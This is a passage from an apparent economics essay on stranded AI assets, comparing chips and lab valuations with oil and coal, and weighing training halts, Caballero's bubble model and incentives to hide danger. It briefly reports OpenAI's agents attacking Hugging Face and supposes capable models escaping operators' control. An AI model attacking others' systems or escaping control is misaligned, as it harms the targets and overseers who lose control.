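| | Oil and coal | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **How long assets last** | Often several decades | A few years for chips, but 20 years for some power contracts |
| **Other uses** | Few for the fuel, some for a power station's site and grid connection | Many for chips, few for local power equipment |
| **Where the value comes from** | Mostly fuel that people already buy | For labs, mostly models that don't exist yet |
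| **Owners** | States, companies and savers around the world | A few companies own much of the equipment, but many savers own their shares |
| **Harm to the owners** | Falls mostly on other people, often much later | Falls mostly on other people in a small accident, and on everyone in the worst case |

The difference in lifespan matters most in practice. Suppose a cloud company buys $20 billion of chips a year and writes off each purchase evenly over five years. Just after each purchase, its chips have a recorded value of $60 billion. If it stops buying, that value falls to $24 billion within two years. After two years without new plants, a fleet of coal plants with 40-year lives and evenly spread ages would still have 90% of its value.

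A restriction announced two years in advance would strand few of the chips that companies already own, because those chips would have lost most of their value by then. But companies keep buying chips, and a company that doubles its purchases every year also doubles the value it has at risk. Whenever a restriction came, the company would still need about two years' notice to avoid large losses. Notice would help less with long power contracts, which would still have years left to run.

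Lab shareholders have more to lose from a training halt than the owners of buildings do. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annual revenue rate of $68 billion. If it never released a better model, kept that revenue, made a 20% profit margin and was valued at 20 times its profit, it would be worth $272 billion, a fall of 82%. If new customers for its existing models doubled its revenue, the fall would still be 64%. By comparison, chip rents fell by only 16% to 30% in the earlier example.

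The multiples are guesses, but quite different ones would still leave a gap. A training halt would also prevent Anthropic from using AI to build better AI, which Mowshowitz reads as the core of its business plan. An oil company's owners don't depend on a breakthrough in the same way. A lab's founders and staff are among those with the most at stake in its shares, and they are also the first to see evidence that a new model is dangerous. A landlord has much less reason to fight a training halt, though it would have more reason to fight a withdrawal.

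A company can also own both businesses that profit from AI and businesses that AI can harm. According to Ornn, Nvidia acquired Hugging Face on 3 September 2026, less than two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked it. Colgan and colleagues would expect such a company to have mixed interests, but Nvidia has far more to lose from a fall in chip sales than from an attack on Hugging Face.

### What a crash would leave behind

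Railway and internet bubbles left tracks and cables that later businesses used for decades. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that an AI crash would leave much less, because chips lose most of their economic value within a few years. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, warns that chips could be obsolete in two or three years. CoreWeave's A100 contract, which runs into 2029, is evidence against the shortest estimates, although the company signed it during a shortage.

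In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026) argues that AI capital could outlast a fall in share prices. In the paper's model, AI does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. They save more of it than workers would, which eventually lowers interest rates and makes a large stock of capital affordable. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of AI capital.

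Investors who priced everything correctly would never take the economy from the low level to the high one. Overoptimistic investors can, if they stay optimistic for long enough. When returns keep disappointing them, their optimism fades:

**optimism after *t* years = starting optimism ÷ (1 + *h* × *t*)**

Here optimism is the extra annual return investors wrongly expect, and *h* is how quickly they learn. If they start out expecting an extra six percentage points and learn fast, with *h* at 1, they expect only 1.2 points after four years. If they start at four points but learn slowly, with *h* at 0.1, they still expect 2.9. The optimism needed to keep the boom going falls as companies build more. If the required optimism is two points by then, the first boom has collapsed and the second continues. Once companies have built enough, the economy no longer needs any optimism, and valuations can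 fall without the capital being lost.

The two arguments can be reconciled. Equipment wears out in Caballero's model too, but at the high level it earns enough for its owners to keep replacing it. A stock of AI capital can therefore outlast individual chips as long as owners are allowed to keep using and replacing them, and a government could withdraw that permission. A ban on new internet cables in 2001 would have left the old ones working for decades, whereas a ban on new AI chips would leave much less working equipment after ten years.

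Caballero doesn't discuss danger. But if frightening evidence made investors lose their optimism faster, it would do the most damage before companies had built enough, and much less afterwards. An investor who believed Caballero's model would have the strongest reason to want such evidence kept quiet while companies were still building.

### Weak demand and danger

Most writing about stranded AI assets, including Storm's and the Bulletin's, is about assets that become stranded because customers won't pay enough, but admitting that AI is dangerous would strand assets that customers still want.

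Losses from weak demand and losses from restrictions tend to happen in opposite circumstances. A model too unreliable to sell is unlikely to escape its operators' control, while the models that frighten researchers most are very capable, and customers would pay a lot to use them. High rents therefore suggest that demand is strong, but they also make a restriction more expensive for owners. On 28 November 2026, renting a B200 GPU cost $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). An owner who had to switch one off then would have lost far more than in a slump.

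Strong demand also makes it easier to find other legal work for the chips. After a training halt, customers would still want to use existing models, whereas if demand collapsed, an owner might find no takers for a chip despite being free to offer it to anyone.

A company can't keep customers for long by hiding that its product is useless, because they will find out for themselves, but it may be able to delay a restriction by hiding evidence that only it has. Fear of weak demand might even lead a company to talk about danger, since a warning can make its technology sound powerful. A company that feared both weak demand and restrictions would have reason to talk freely about the danger of AI in general while being guarded about what it had found in its own models.

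The distinction also matters to governments because they may have to pay compensation. RWE could demand money for coal plants that the Dutch government wanted to close, but nobody compensates a company for losing its customers. The owner of a half-empty data centre might therefore welcome a safety rule that came with compensation. A government that plans to pay for stranded AI equipment should find out what the equipment was earning before the rule was announced.
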